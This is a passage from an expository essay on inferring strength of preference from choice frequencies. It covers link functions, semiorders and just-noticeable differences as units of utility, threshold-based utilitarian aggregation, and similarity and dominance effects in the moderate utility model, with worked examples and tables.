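Most analysts have a few options and want one number for each utility gap, so they assume a link function, and the sizes of the gaps depend on the curve they pick. A choice probability of 0.99 corresponds to a utility gap 4.2 times as large as a probability of 0.75 does with the logistic curve, 3.4 times with the normal, and 5.6 times with the Laplace. With a sufficiently rich set of options, analysts would not need to assume a link function. The experimenter with the sugar could place the cups by repeated halving, plot the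 choice probabilities against the distances between them, and see which curve the probabilities followed.

### What can we infer without a link function?

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter regard the logistic and normal curves as "convenience assumptions" that make estimation easy but have little basis in psychological theory. In their distribution-free Fechnerian models, they assume only that a person chooses more reliably when her preference is stronger. A theory of how people value options then implies inequalities between choice probabilities, and the analyst tests whether the observed frequencies are consistent with them.

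The three shoppers who could win $100 with a 10 per cent chance, win $40 with a 50 per cent chance, or take a sure $25 illustrate how much this leaves. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter assume that a gamble paying m dollars with probability q has the utility

q × (m^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r).

Here r is the shopper's sensitivity to risk, which is positive for risk-averse shoppers and negative for risk-seeking ones. Shopper A has an r of −0.4, B has 1.2 and C has 0.8.

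The gap between the $100 gamble and the $40 gamble equals the gap between the $40 gamble and the sure $25 when r is about 1.02. Above that value, the second gap is larger. So if a shopper chooses the sure $25 over the $40 gamble more reliably than the $40 gamble over the $100 gamble, an analyst can conclude that r exceeds 1.02, whatever the link function. B shows this pattern, so B is risk averse. A and C show the opposite pattern, which is much less informative. Combined with all three shoppers' ranking (the sure $25 first, the $100 gamble last), it allows any r between about −0.47 and 1.02, a range that includes both risk seekers and clearly risk-averse people. Other gambles would divide this range at other points, so an analyst who cares about the sign of r could choose gambles that switch order near zero.

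Even the conclusion about B assumes that strength of preference is the difference between two utilities. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter find that how a theory constructs strengths from utilities can affect its predictions as much as the utilities themselves. Their framework also covers theories that don't assign a utility to each option, such as regret theory, in which a person compares what she would get from one option with what she would have got from the other.

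### The wagers at Stanford

Davidson and Marschak tried to test whether real choices satisfy conditions of this kind. They had planned to offer the same pairs repeatedly and count how often each option was chosen. In a pilot study, however, people almost always gave the same answer each time, apparently because they remembered it, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. Luce similarly worried that one person's repeated choices are not independent samples. If the woman picks tea today because she remembers picking it yesterday, her hundred choices contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. Experiments with weights or tones largely avoid this problem because the subject can't tell when a stimulus is repeated.

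The main experiment therefore never repeated a pair. Seventeen students from an elementary logic class each made 319 choices over three sessions, 304 of them designed to test transitivity. Each choice was between two wagers for small sums, and a die decided the outcome. The die had one nonsense syllable on three faces and a different one on the other three, so that nobody would have a favourite side. The students played about a third of their choices for real money and did not know in advance which ones.

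Davidson and Marschak had only one answer per pair, so they could not estimate any choice probabilities. They looked instead for cycles, in which a student picked wager 1 over wager 2, wager 2 over wager 3, and wager 3 over wager 1. Someone who wavers will occasionally produce a cycle even if her choice probabilities are transitive, so they needed to know how many cycles to expect. If every combination of the three probabilities for a triple were equally likely, 25 per cent of triples would be cyclical. Restricting the combinations to those that strong transitivity allows would lower the figure to 13.75 per cent.

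A second test applied the same reasoning to utility gaps. One card offered a choice between an even chance of losing 6 cents or winning 24 and an even chance of winning 5 or 13. If someone who maximises expected utility picks the first wager, the step from 13 to 24 cents is worth more to her than the step from losing 6 to winning 5. With three such cards, she compares three gaps in pairs, and her answers can again form a cycle.

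| | Wagers | Utility gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Triples per student | 76 | 76 |
| Cycles expected without transitivity | 25% | 25% |
| Cycles expected under strong transitivity | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| Cycles observed | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| Students for whom Davidson and Marschak accepted strong transitivity | 15 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

The two exceptions were different students in the two tests. For any one student, the rule for accepting strong transitivity had a 10 per cent chance of error in either direction. Cycles became rarer with practice, falling from 13.4 per cent in the first session to 7.4 per cent in the third. They were about twice as common in triples where the average winnings from the two wagers on each card differed by no more than half a cent (20.3 per cent) as in the rest (9.3 per cent). This is expected if close options are harder to choose between.

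A simpler explanation for the low number of cycles is that the students may have followed a rule of thumb, such as choosing the wager with the higher average winnings or the safer one. Davidson and Marschak tested this on triples where, if a student's choices were transitive, her first two answers made one answer to the third card more likely. Transitivity predicted the third answer correctly 82 per cent of the time, average winnings 72 per cent, and a student's general taste for safe or risky wagers 69 per cent.

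Davidson and Marschak did not test the quadruple condition, and the wager test would give the same result if the students had no cardinal utilities. A student who always followed a fixed ranking would produce no cycles, but her choices would give no information about the distances between options. The gap test is better evidence of a cardinal scale because it compares differences, but it derives those comparisons from expected utility, not from how reliably a student chooses. The experiment therefore gives little direct support for treating differences in choice frequency as differences in utility.

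### Does the scale measure how much someone cares?

If a person's choices passed every test, Debreu's theorem would establish that she chooses as if she compared utility gaps, but not that those gaps correspond to how much she cares.

Part of the scale's form is conventional. The ratios of Luce's v order the choice probabilities exactly as the differences of u do. Options at 0, 1 and 2 on the u scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the v scale, so they are no longer equally spaced. Debreu's scale is unique among scales that represent choice probabilities by differences, but the choices do not show that differences are the right representation.

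The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection: psychologists often treat an attribute as a quantity merely because it is ordered. He calls this the psychometricians' fallacy. Army ranks are ordered, but there is no fact about whether the step from sergeant to lieutenant is twice the step from lieutenant to captain. Michell argues that whether an attribute has quantitative structure is an empirical hypothesis, and that fitting a model that assumes the structure does not test it. Preferences could be like ranks. Fitting a logit model to the man's sandwich choices would produce estimated gaps between the fillings even for the first table, where no gaps exist.

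Defenders of the method can reply that the quadruple condition is the kind of test Michell asks for. The man ranked the fillings consistently and still failed it, so passing would be informative. I think this reply answers the charge that the inference rests on order alone, though the test is hard to carry out.

The man would have to choose from each pair about 550 times before a difference between 75 and 80 per cent exceeded two standard errors, and by then he would remember his earlier answers. Solvability is even harder to test, because no finite experiment can confirm that an option exists for every probability.

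Passing the test would also leave open what the scale measures. The woman choosing between QR codes is again an example. She earns a euro for every black square in the code she picks, and has only a few seconds to look. If every extra euro matters equally to her, and her accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers of squares, as Weber's law would suggest, she picks a code with 100 squares over one with 50 as often as she picks one with 200 over one with 100. Given a continuous enough range of codes, her choices satisfy both of Debreu's conditions and yield a unique scale. That scale makes the two gaps equal, although the first is worth 50 euros to her and the second is worth 100. It therefore measures how easily she can tell the codes apart.

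Agreement with a second method would be better evidence that the scale measures value. Davidson and Marschak derive one such check from a stronger version of the quadruple condition for even-chance wagers:

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) if and only if the person chooses an even chance of a or d over an even chance of b or c at least half the time.

If the woman with the drinks really prefers tea to coffee more strongly than apples to pears, she should usually prefer a coin toss for tea or a pear to a coin toss for coffee or an apple. Both options are gambles, so a dislike of gambling should not favour either. The woman with the QR codes would fail this check. Her choice frequencies imply that she should be indifferent between a code with 100 squares and a coin toss for a code with 200 or 50. If someone told her the numbers, she would take the coin toss, which is worth 125 euros on average.

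## Can the smallest noticeable difference serve as a unit of utility?

Even when a person's choices determine her utility scale, the unit of that scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one woman's utilities and her noise scale by ten leaves her predicted choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from these utilities whether she cares more about her tea than her neighbour does about his. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest perceivable increment of pleasure as a natural unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). "Just perceivable increments of pleasure," he wrote, "of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." He regarded this as a first principle that nobody could prove.

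Fechner had already counted just-noticeable differences to measure sensation. If Edgeworth was right, counting them could also measure how much more someone values one option than another, and the counts for different people could be added together. Many economists thought adding utilities across people was impossible. William Stanley Jevons, whom Narens and Luce (1983) quote, saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another.

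### Luce's cups of coffee

Ordinary utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive, which rules out a smallest noticeable difference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. His example is someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

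Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, states the axioms in a simpler form due to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes. With a ≻ b for "she prefers a to b", they are:

- She never prefers an option to itself.
- If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for any option d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

Preference is still transitive under these axioms. Setting d = c in the third axiom gives a ≻ c or c ≻ c, and the first axiom rules out c ≻ c, so a ≻ c.

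For a finite set of options, the axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a threshold δ such that

a ≻ b if and only if u(a) − u(b) > δ.

A threshold implies the second and third axioms. In the second, whichever of a and c has the higher utility must exceed both b and d in utility by more than δ. In the third, the utilities of a and c differ by more than 2δ, so no option d can be within δ of both.

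### Counting the steps

Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference when one cup has over 20 per cent more sugar than another, and the experimenter can use any amount of sugar. He starts from one cube and looks for the first cup that she likes less, which has just over 1.2 cubes. Repeating this, he reaches about 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07 cubes. The two-cube cup is therefore more than three thresholds below the one-cube cup, but not more than four. If he starts from four cubes, he reaches 4.8 in one step and would pass five in the second. The gap between four and five cubes is therefore more than one threshold and at most two.

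Any utility function with the same threshold must agree with these counts, so going from two cubes to one is a bigger improvement for her than going from five to four. We could not learn this from a ranking of the cups. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, call such a scale "almost unique". Here, the larger improvement could be anywhere between 1.5 and 4 times the smaller one.

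The looseness comes from the space between thresholds. Both of these scales fit the drinker's preferences, and each measures how many thresholds a cup lies below the cup with one cube:

| Cubes of sugar | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.52 | 2 |
| Second scale | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

On the first scale, adding the first tenth of a cube makes slightly more difference than adding the second tenth. On the second scale, it makes only a ninth as much difference. The drinker would make the same choices either way, because she can't distinguish 1 from 1.1 or 1.1 from 1.2. More generally, an analyst can stretch or squeeze the scale within one threshold as he likes, as long as he repeats the pattern in all the others.

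The count also depends on having enough options. If the experimenter had only the cups with one and five cubes, he would learn that they were more than one threshold apart, but not that they were more than eight apart.

### A link function that jumps

A threshold is a link function with a jump. When the utility gap exceeds δ, the person always picks the better option. When it doesn't, Luce's theory does not specify how she chooses. If she tosses a coin, the probability that she picks the better option jumps from one half to 1 at the threshold.

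Real choices usually change more gradually. With the usual reliability of 75 per cent and the logistic curve, the threshold is 1.1 times the noise scale. For the woman who chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten, the gap between the two is then exactly two thresholds. Her choice probability of 0.6 between apples and pears implies a gap of 0.37 of a threshold, which a semiorder would classify as indifference. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that the lost information can be kept by defining a separate semiorder for each level of reliability. As the required reliability falls towards 50 per cent, the thresholds shrink and the scale becomes more precise.

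Horan combines the jump with Luce's choice axiom. A person first discards any option that is noticeably worse than another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their values. Suppose four teas have values of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and she notices when one is worth more than five times another. Offered all four, she discards the last and picks the others with probabilities of 57, 29 and 14 per cent. When she chooses between two teas, her choices follow the logistic curve until one is worth five times the other, at which point she picks the better tea 83 per cent of the time. Beyond that ratio, she picks it every time.

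She never picks the worst tea over the best, so an analyst can't infer from that pair alone how far apart they are. But he can infer it from her choices involving the tea worth 4. She picks the best tea over that one at odds of 2 to 1, and that one over the worst at 4 to 1, so the best is worth eight times the worst. Horan shows that such chains determine the ratio of any two values they connect, and that options no chain connects can't be compared. In his model, the odds measure distance, so the threshold is no longer the unit. It marks the point at which direct comparisons stop giving any information about distance.

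### Adding up thresholds across people

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz turned Edgeworth's principle into a voting rule in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings* (1952). They supposed that each person can distinguish a finite number of levels of preference. Their rule adds everyone's levels for each alternative and picks the one with the highest total. The rule follows from three assumptions, which an example with two people illustrates. Suppose plan X puts Ann at level 5 and Ben at level 1, while plan Y puts Ann at level 2 and Ben at level 3.

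1. Only differences between levels matter, so we can subtract 2 from Ann's levels and 1 from Ben's. X becomes (3, 0) and Y becomes (0, 2).
2. It doesn't matter who is at which level, so (0, 2) is as good as (2, 0).
3. Making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, so (3, 0) is better than (2, 0).

X is therefore better than Y, which agrees with the totals of 6 and 5. The second step in the argument is the controversial one, because it treats a step for Ann as equal to a step for Ben.

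The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached the same conclusion in 1975 without directly assuming that everyone's steps are equal. He proposed that if at least half the people prefer x to y, and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. (He added a condition for odd numbers of people.) People whose loss under x is too small to notice don't count as preferring y, so noticeable gains to half the population outweigh unnoticeable losses to the other half.

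Now suppose two of four people gain exactly one threshold and the other two lose exactly one. If the gains were slightly larger and the losses slightly smaller, Ng's principle would call the change an improvement. If the gains were slightly smaller and the losses slightly larger, it would call the change a deterioration. As long as social welfare changes smoothly, the exact case must leave it the same. Two such changes in a row give:

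| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Society is as well off as before, although Ann has gained two thresholds and Dev has lost two. The same argument works for any two people, so thresholds must count equally for everyone.

Argenziano and Gilboa's Consistency axiom applies when one person's goods change and everyone else's stay exactly the same. Society prefers such a change if and only if that person does, so the axiom doesn't require counting how many people favor it. If she can't tell the difference, society is indifferent too, which means that society must have a threshold of its own.

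The sum follows from matching the thresholds. If Ann gains exactly one threshold, she is on the verge of noticing, so society must be on the verge of preferring the change. Social welfare has therefore risen by exactly one social threshold, whatever Ben has. If Ben then gains two thresholds, social welfare rises by two more. For allocations that are whole numbers of thresholds apart,

u₀ = c + the sum over all people of (δ₀/δᵢ) × uᵢ,

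where u₀ is social welfare, c is a constant, δ₀ is society's threshold, and uᵢ and δᵢ are each person's utility and threshold. A person's utility gets more weight the smaller her threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls his own result unweighted, but he points out that they are the same. If we measure everyone's utility in thresholds, all the weights are equal.

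Their theorem resembles an earlier one by Itzhak Gilboa and Robert Lapson. A 1990 version of that work contained two interpretations of the theorem, one about uncertainty and one about society, but *Aggregation of Semiorders* (1995) included only the one about uncertainty.

Argenziano and Gilboa defend the rule by arguing that it explains moral judgments many people already make. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the door, while another driver barely notices, so the rule gives the disabled driver the closer space. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents buys, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more. Taking $100 from a rich person therefore usually lowers their utility by fewer thresholds than taking it from a poor person would, which supports progressive taxation. They treat the number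 of thresholds at stake as a psychological question that science could in principle answer.

They also object that Ng's principle would allow society to take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which they consider a kind of deception. Ng replies that summing utilities would allow such a transfer whichever axiom the sum is derived from, once all the side effects are included. His principle wouldn't allow taking a cent from each of a million people to make one person rich, because it requires at least half the people to gain noticeably.

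Ng points out another limitation of Consistency, which is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own consumption. If Ann's extra goods are cigarettes that she smokes beside Ben, society shouldn't simply follow Ann's preference. Holding other people's utility fixed, instead of their goods, repairs the axiom, but then consumer choice data are no longer enough to apply it. Even for private goods, Ng expects market data to be too coarse to reveal thresholds, so economists may need experiments. *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) proposes a method for finding these thresholds.

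### The taster of forty wines

Suppose one taster can rank forty wines, each noticeably better than the next, while another can distinguish only four levels of quality among the same wines. The first has at least 39 thresholds between the worst wine and the best, and the second may have only three. By Edgeworth's principle, swapping the worst wine for the best matters about 13 times as much for the first. Yet she may enjoy wine only mildly, while the second taster looks forward all week to a good bottle.

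In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen objected to Goodman and Markowitz that someone who distinguishes few levels may feel more strongly about the differences between them than someone who distinguishes many. Kenneth Arrow objected that people would receive a larger share simply because they were more sensitive.

Defenders can reply that the relevant threshold is the smallest difference that affects a person's preferences. A taster who can identify forty wines but doesn't mind which she drinks has only one level of preference. This answers part of the objection, but a taster who always picks the slightly better wine still has forty levels, even if she hardly cares about the difference. On the logistic curve, the threshold is also proportional to the noise scale. If two people care equally about wine but one person's choices have twice the noise scale, the rule gives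 that person half as much weight.

Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar case and accept that giving the better wine to the connoisseur seems unfair. They attribute this to the belief that the other person could learn to appreciate it, and propose a model in which drinking good wine makes people more sensitive to it. In the model, w bottles of good wine give a person A × ln(1 + w) thresholds, where A is her sensitivity. If the connoisseur's A is 4 and the beginner's is 1, and they have ten bottles to share, the total number of thresholds is largest when the connoisseur gets 8.6 bottles and the beginner gets 1.4.

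Now add a second period with another ten bottles, and suppose the beginner's sensitivity rises by 3 × (1 − e^(−w)) after she drinks w bottles in the first period. The best plan then gives her about 3 bottles in the first period and 4.9 in the second, compared with 1.4 in each if she can't learn. The reply therefore helps only people who can become more discriminating, and even they get more wine in the first period mainly because it will make them more sensitive later. It doesn't address Sen's beginner, who already cares a great deal.

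Ng responds to worries about inequality by arguing that favouring the worse off makes sense for income but not for utility. An extra dollar already adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, so giving less weight to the rich person's utility as well would discount his gains twice. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that thresholds measure utility. But Sen objects that they may not, and if they don't, correcting the count of thresholds doesn't discount anything twice.

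The argument from Consistency depends heavily on the requirement that society ignore differences a person can't notice. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that without it, society could give any person's thresholds extra weight. It could count each of the beginner's steps 13 times and still respect every preference that either taster expresses about her own wine. They defend the requirement as reasonable, since the difference doesn't matter to the only person it affects. Someone who agrees with Sen could accept that and still deny that the smallest differences people do notice are equally important. Choice data can reveal each person's thresholds, but the claim that they matter equally comes from the axiom.

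Sen also argued that the count depends on which options exist. If a shop stocks only four wines, the expert can show at most four levels of preference, and every new wine may reveal another level. Argenziano and Gilboa avoid this by assuming that goods come in continuously varying quantities, so there is always an option at the next threshold. That makes the count definite in theory, but counting would be hard in practice with wines, and harder still with jobs or medical treatments.

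One person's trade-offs can be used to test whether her thresholds are equal. Suppose the expert would rather have the worst wine and a mild headache than the best wine and a severe one, and still prefers each of the forty wines to the next when she has a severe headache. If a single threshold applies to all her preferences, the 39 steps between wines plus her preference for the worst wine with a mild headache mean that the two headaches are more than 40 thresholds apart. If headaches vary continuously, she should notice at least 40 steps between mild and severe. If she notices only three, no single threshold fits all her preferences, and counting noticeable differences understates how much she cares about headaches compared with wine. This test doesn't work between two people, because neither makes these trade-offs for both of them. An impartial observer could choose between one person's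 wine and another's headache, but the choice would reveal the observer's preferences.

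## Why do similarity and dominance break the link?

Most of the models so far assume that a choice between two options depends only on how much the person values each one, not on how alike they are. Debreu gave an example of what this assumption leaves out in his 1960 review of the book in which Luce presented his choice axiom. The example later became famous as a story about a red bus and a blue bus, but Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, notes that Debreu originally wrote about music.

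### Two recordings of one symphony

Suppose a listener is choosing among a recording of Debussy's string quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. He picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and between the two Beethoven recordings he picks each half the time. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on offer, so we can give Debussy a value of 3 and each Beethoven recording a value of 2. Offered all three, the listener should pick Debussy with probability 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7. Adding a second recording of the symphony would therefore change his usual choice from Debussy to Beethoven, even though he doesn't care who conducts.

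The listener more plausibly decides between the composers first. He would then still pick Debussy with probability 3/5 and each Beethoven recording with probability 1/5. The odds of Debussy against a particular Beethoven recording would rise from 3:2 in the pair to 3:1 in the full menu. An analyst who took the logarithm of those odds as the utility gap would get 0.41 from the pair and 1.10 from the menu of three, even though the listener likes each piece as much as before. Luce's axiom would therefore fail for larger menus, as would the idea that the shares of a menu stand in fixed ratios of value.

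An analyst who only ever offers two options at a time can accept Debreu's objection and still read choice frequencies as utility gaps. If Debussy has a utility of 0.41 and each Beethoven recording has a utility of 0, the logistic curve gives all three of the listener's pair probabilities correctly.

One could also try to save the axiom by counting the two Beethoven recordings as a single option. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, point out that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. Someone who cares about conductors has three options in that shop. They therefore define duplicates by behaviour, counting two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else.

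In their own model, the attribute rule, a person first chooses an attribute with probability proportional to its value, and then picks an option that has it. Suppose a traveller chooses a bus over a train 60 per cent of the time and doesn't care about the colour of the bus. If she can take the train or a bus in any of three colours, Luce's axiom implies that she takes the train 18 per cent of the time. Under the attribute rule, she takes it 40 per cent of the time and each bus 20 per cent. When no two options share an attribute, the rule is the same as Luce's.

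### Paris plus twenty dollars

Luce reported an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that does apply to choices between two options. A woman is split between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. Offered a choice between Paris alone and Paris with $20 in cash, she always takes the trip with the $20. But she still sometimes picks Rome over Paris with $20. This seems reasonable, since $20 is too little to decide where she goes on holiday.

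No strong utility model allows it:

1. She picks Paris over Rome half the time, so the two trips have the same utility.
2. Paris with $20 is therefore exactly as far above Rome as it is above Paris.
3. The choice probability depends only on the utility gap, so she must pick Paris with $20 over Rome as often as she picks it over Paris, which is every time.

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, traces this kind of example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. It also describes a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still can't decide. When an impatient parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

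The example works nearly as well if the woman doesn't always take the $20. This matters because Luce's formula applies only when nobody picks one option over another with certainty, as Becker and DeGroot (1974) explain in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*. Suppose she takes the $20 99 per cent of the time, because she occasionally misreads the offer, and slightly prefers Rome to Paris, picking it 55 per cent of the time. The logistic curve still implies that she will pick Paris with $20 over Rome 98.8 per cent of the time.

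The same problem arises with other curves, and even in models that don't use utility differences. It affects every model that satisfies what psychologists call simple scalability, which means that each option has one number, and the probability of choosing it over another option rises with its own number and falls with the other's. Whatever the formula, if Paris and Rome have the same number, they must do equally well against Paris with $20. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that simple scalability is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, so any violation of strong transitivity rules out every model of this kind.

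The woman takes the $20 so reliably because Paris with $20 dominates Paris, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so she has nothing to weigh. To choose between Paris and Rome, she has to weigh museums against ruins and one cuisine against another, and a small bonus does little to make that easier. Her near-certainty about the $20 therefore shows that the comparison is easy, not that the utility gap is large. Suppose she also picks Paris over a weekend at a motorway hotel 99 per cent of the time. If log-odds measured utility gaps, both gaps would be 4.6, and $20 would be worth as much to her as going to Paris instead of the motorway hotel.

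### Rectangles and lotteries

Tversky and Russo tested the same idea on prison inmates in Michigan, who had to pick the larger of two rectangles by area. He and Natenzon describe the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time when choosing between them. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent over the one with a different shape.

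Areas are easy to measure, so we can check the usual inference from frequency to size. The large rectangle exceeded each of the other two by the same area, but an analyst using the log-odds would conclude that one difference was about 2.4 times the other.

An experiment with lotteries gave results for preferences similar to those for perceptual judgments of area. In 2012 Soltani, De Martino and Camerer recorded thousands of choices by 21 students at the California Institute of Technology. For each student, they adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until the student picked them about equally often, then offered slightly changed versions. One version dominated the safer lottery, and the students picked it over the safer lottery 95 per cent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 per cent of the time. Another version was dominated by the safer lottery, and the students picked it over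 the safer lottery 4 per cent of the time and over the risky one 33 per cent of the time.

A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, quoted by He and Natenzon, found that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy weaker versions of it.

### Dividing the gap by a distance

Thurstone's general law already allows for similarity, through the correlation between fluctuations in the two options' values. If the woman wants Paris more on some days than on others, the values of Paris and Paris with $20 rise and fall together, so the difference between them hardly changes.

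Suppose each trip's value has a standard deviation of 1, the two Paris trips have a correlation of 0.999, and the $20 adds 0.1 to the average value. The difference in value between the Paris trips has a standard deviation of 0.045, so she takes the $20 about 99 per cent of the time. If the fluctuations for Rome are independent, the difference between Paris with $20 and Rome has a standard deviation of 1.41, so she picks Paris with $20 only 53 per cent of the time. Case V can't produce this pattern because it gives every pair the same correlation.

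In 1976 the psychologist Henry Halff proposed a more general formula, the moderate utility model:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)).

F is an increasing link function, and d(a,b) measures how different the two options are. d must be a distance, which means it is the same in both directions, is zero only between an option and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality (going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b). For the same utility gap, a greater distance brings the choice probability closer to one half. In Thurstone's model with correlated fluctuations, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' fluctuations. If all distances between different options are equal, the formula reduces to a strong utility model.

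Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model is another special case, and explains dominance particularly well. A person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and eliminates any option that lacks it. Features that both options share can't decide the choice, so

P(a,b) = (weight of the features only a has) / (weight of the features only one of them has).

Suppose Paris and Rome each have features with a total weight of 100 and no features in common, and the $20 has a weight of 1. Paris alone has no feature that Paris with $20 lacks, so the woman picks Paris with $20 over Paris alone with probability 1. She picks Paris with $20 over Rome with probability 101/201, or 50.2 per cent. Even if the bonus were one cent, she would always pick Paris with the bonus over Paris alone.

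The moderate utility formula breaks the order claim, that a higher choice probability shows a larger utility gap. Compare a choice between two similar flats with a choice between two very different jobs, using the logistic curve:

| | Utility gap | Distance | Ratio | Choice probability | Average loss from picking the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
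| Two jobs | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The person chooses much more reliably between the flats, although the gap between the jobs is ten times as large. An analyst who ignored the distances would conclude that the gap between the flats was ten times the gap between the jobs, which is wrong by a factor of 100. He would also underestimate how much the person loses through mistakes. In the table, the person picks the worse job 45 per cent of the time and loses 1 each time, an average loss of 0.45. From the frequency alone, the analyst would infer a gap of 0.2 and an average loss of only 0.09. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, makes the same point about underestimating losses in choices such as health insurance, where people may waver because the plans are hard to compare, even if one is much better.

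He and Natenzon define strength of preference as the whole ratio, the gap divided by the distance. A stronger preference then always goes with a higher choice probability, because F is increasing. But under this definition, choice frequency doesn't measure how much more a person values one option than another. The person's preference between the flats is ten times as strong as her preference between the jobs, though she would lose far more by taking the wrong job. The ratios also don't add up the way utility gaps do. Suppose the utility of Paris with $20 is 0.1 above that of Paris, at a distance of 0.05, and the utility of Paris is 1 above that of Rome, at a distance of 5. The two ratios are 2 and 0.2, which sum to 2.2, but the ratio between Paris with $20 and Rome is only about 0.22.

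### What the moderate utility model predicts

A model that gave every pair its own distance could fit almost anything if the distances were unrestricted. The triangle inequality prevents this, as Halff showed. Suppose the ratio for a over b and the ratio for b over c are both at least r, where r isn't negative. Then:

1. u(a) − u(b) ≥ r × d(a,b), and u(b) − u(c) ≥ r × d(b,c).
2. Adding these gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ r × (d(a,b) + d(b,c)).
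3. By the triangle inequality, the sum of those distances is at least d(a,c), so the ratio for a over c is also at least r.

The probability of choosing a over c, P(a,c), therefore can't be lower than both P(a,b) and P(b,c). He and Natenzon prove a slightly stricter version and its converse. For a finite set of options, the model fits if and only if choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. This means that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, P(a,c) must exceed the smaller of the two, unless all three are equal. Without the triangle inequality, the model implies only weak transitivity.

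Besides the rectangles and the lotteries, He and Natenzon apply this test to hundreds of mating decisions by female túngara frogs, which choose males by their calls:

| Experiment | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | Minimum for P(a,c) under strong transitivity | P(a,c) must exceed, under moderate transitivity | Observed P(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Lotteries, dominating option | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
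| Lotteries, dominated option | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Frogs | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Moderate transitivity is still a strict condition. If a person picks a over b and b over c 95 per cent of the time, weak transitivity allows her to pick a over c only 51 per cent of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95 per cent. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of choice probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity.

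We can also infer something about the distances from the choices. Suppose someone picks a over b more reliably than a over c, and picks b over c at least half the time but less reliably than she makes either of the other two choices. Then a must be closer to b than to c. He and Natenzon found that the distances inferred this way from the lotteries and the frogs agreed with the measurable attributes, such as prize and probability, so the distances are less likely to be merely a device for fitting the data.

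The choices reveal much less about the utility gaps. They determine which of two options has the higher utility, but in the proof of their theorem He and Natenzon fit any moderately transitive choices with utilities that are evenly spaced whole numbers. The gaps can even fall in the opposite order to the choice probabilities. For the woman with the hot drinks, utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for cocoa fit all three choice frequencies:

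| Pair | Choice frequency | Utility gap | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over cocoa | 0.92 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.03 |
| Tea over coffee | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee over cocoa | 0.60 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and the ratios fall in the same order as the frequencies, so some link function connects them. On this account, her preference for coffee over cocoa is twice as strong as her preference for tea over coffee, though she chooses between tea and coffee far more reliably. An analyst who assumes the logistic curve can rule this out, but he can still conclude only that the tea–coffee gap is between about 2.4 and 63 times the coffee–cocoa gap. To narrow the range, he would have to measure the distances another way, for example from the drinks' attributes.

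### Hard comparisons or different people?

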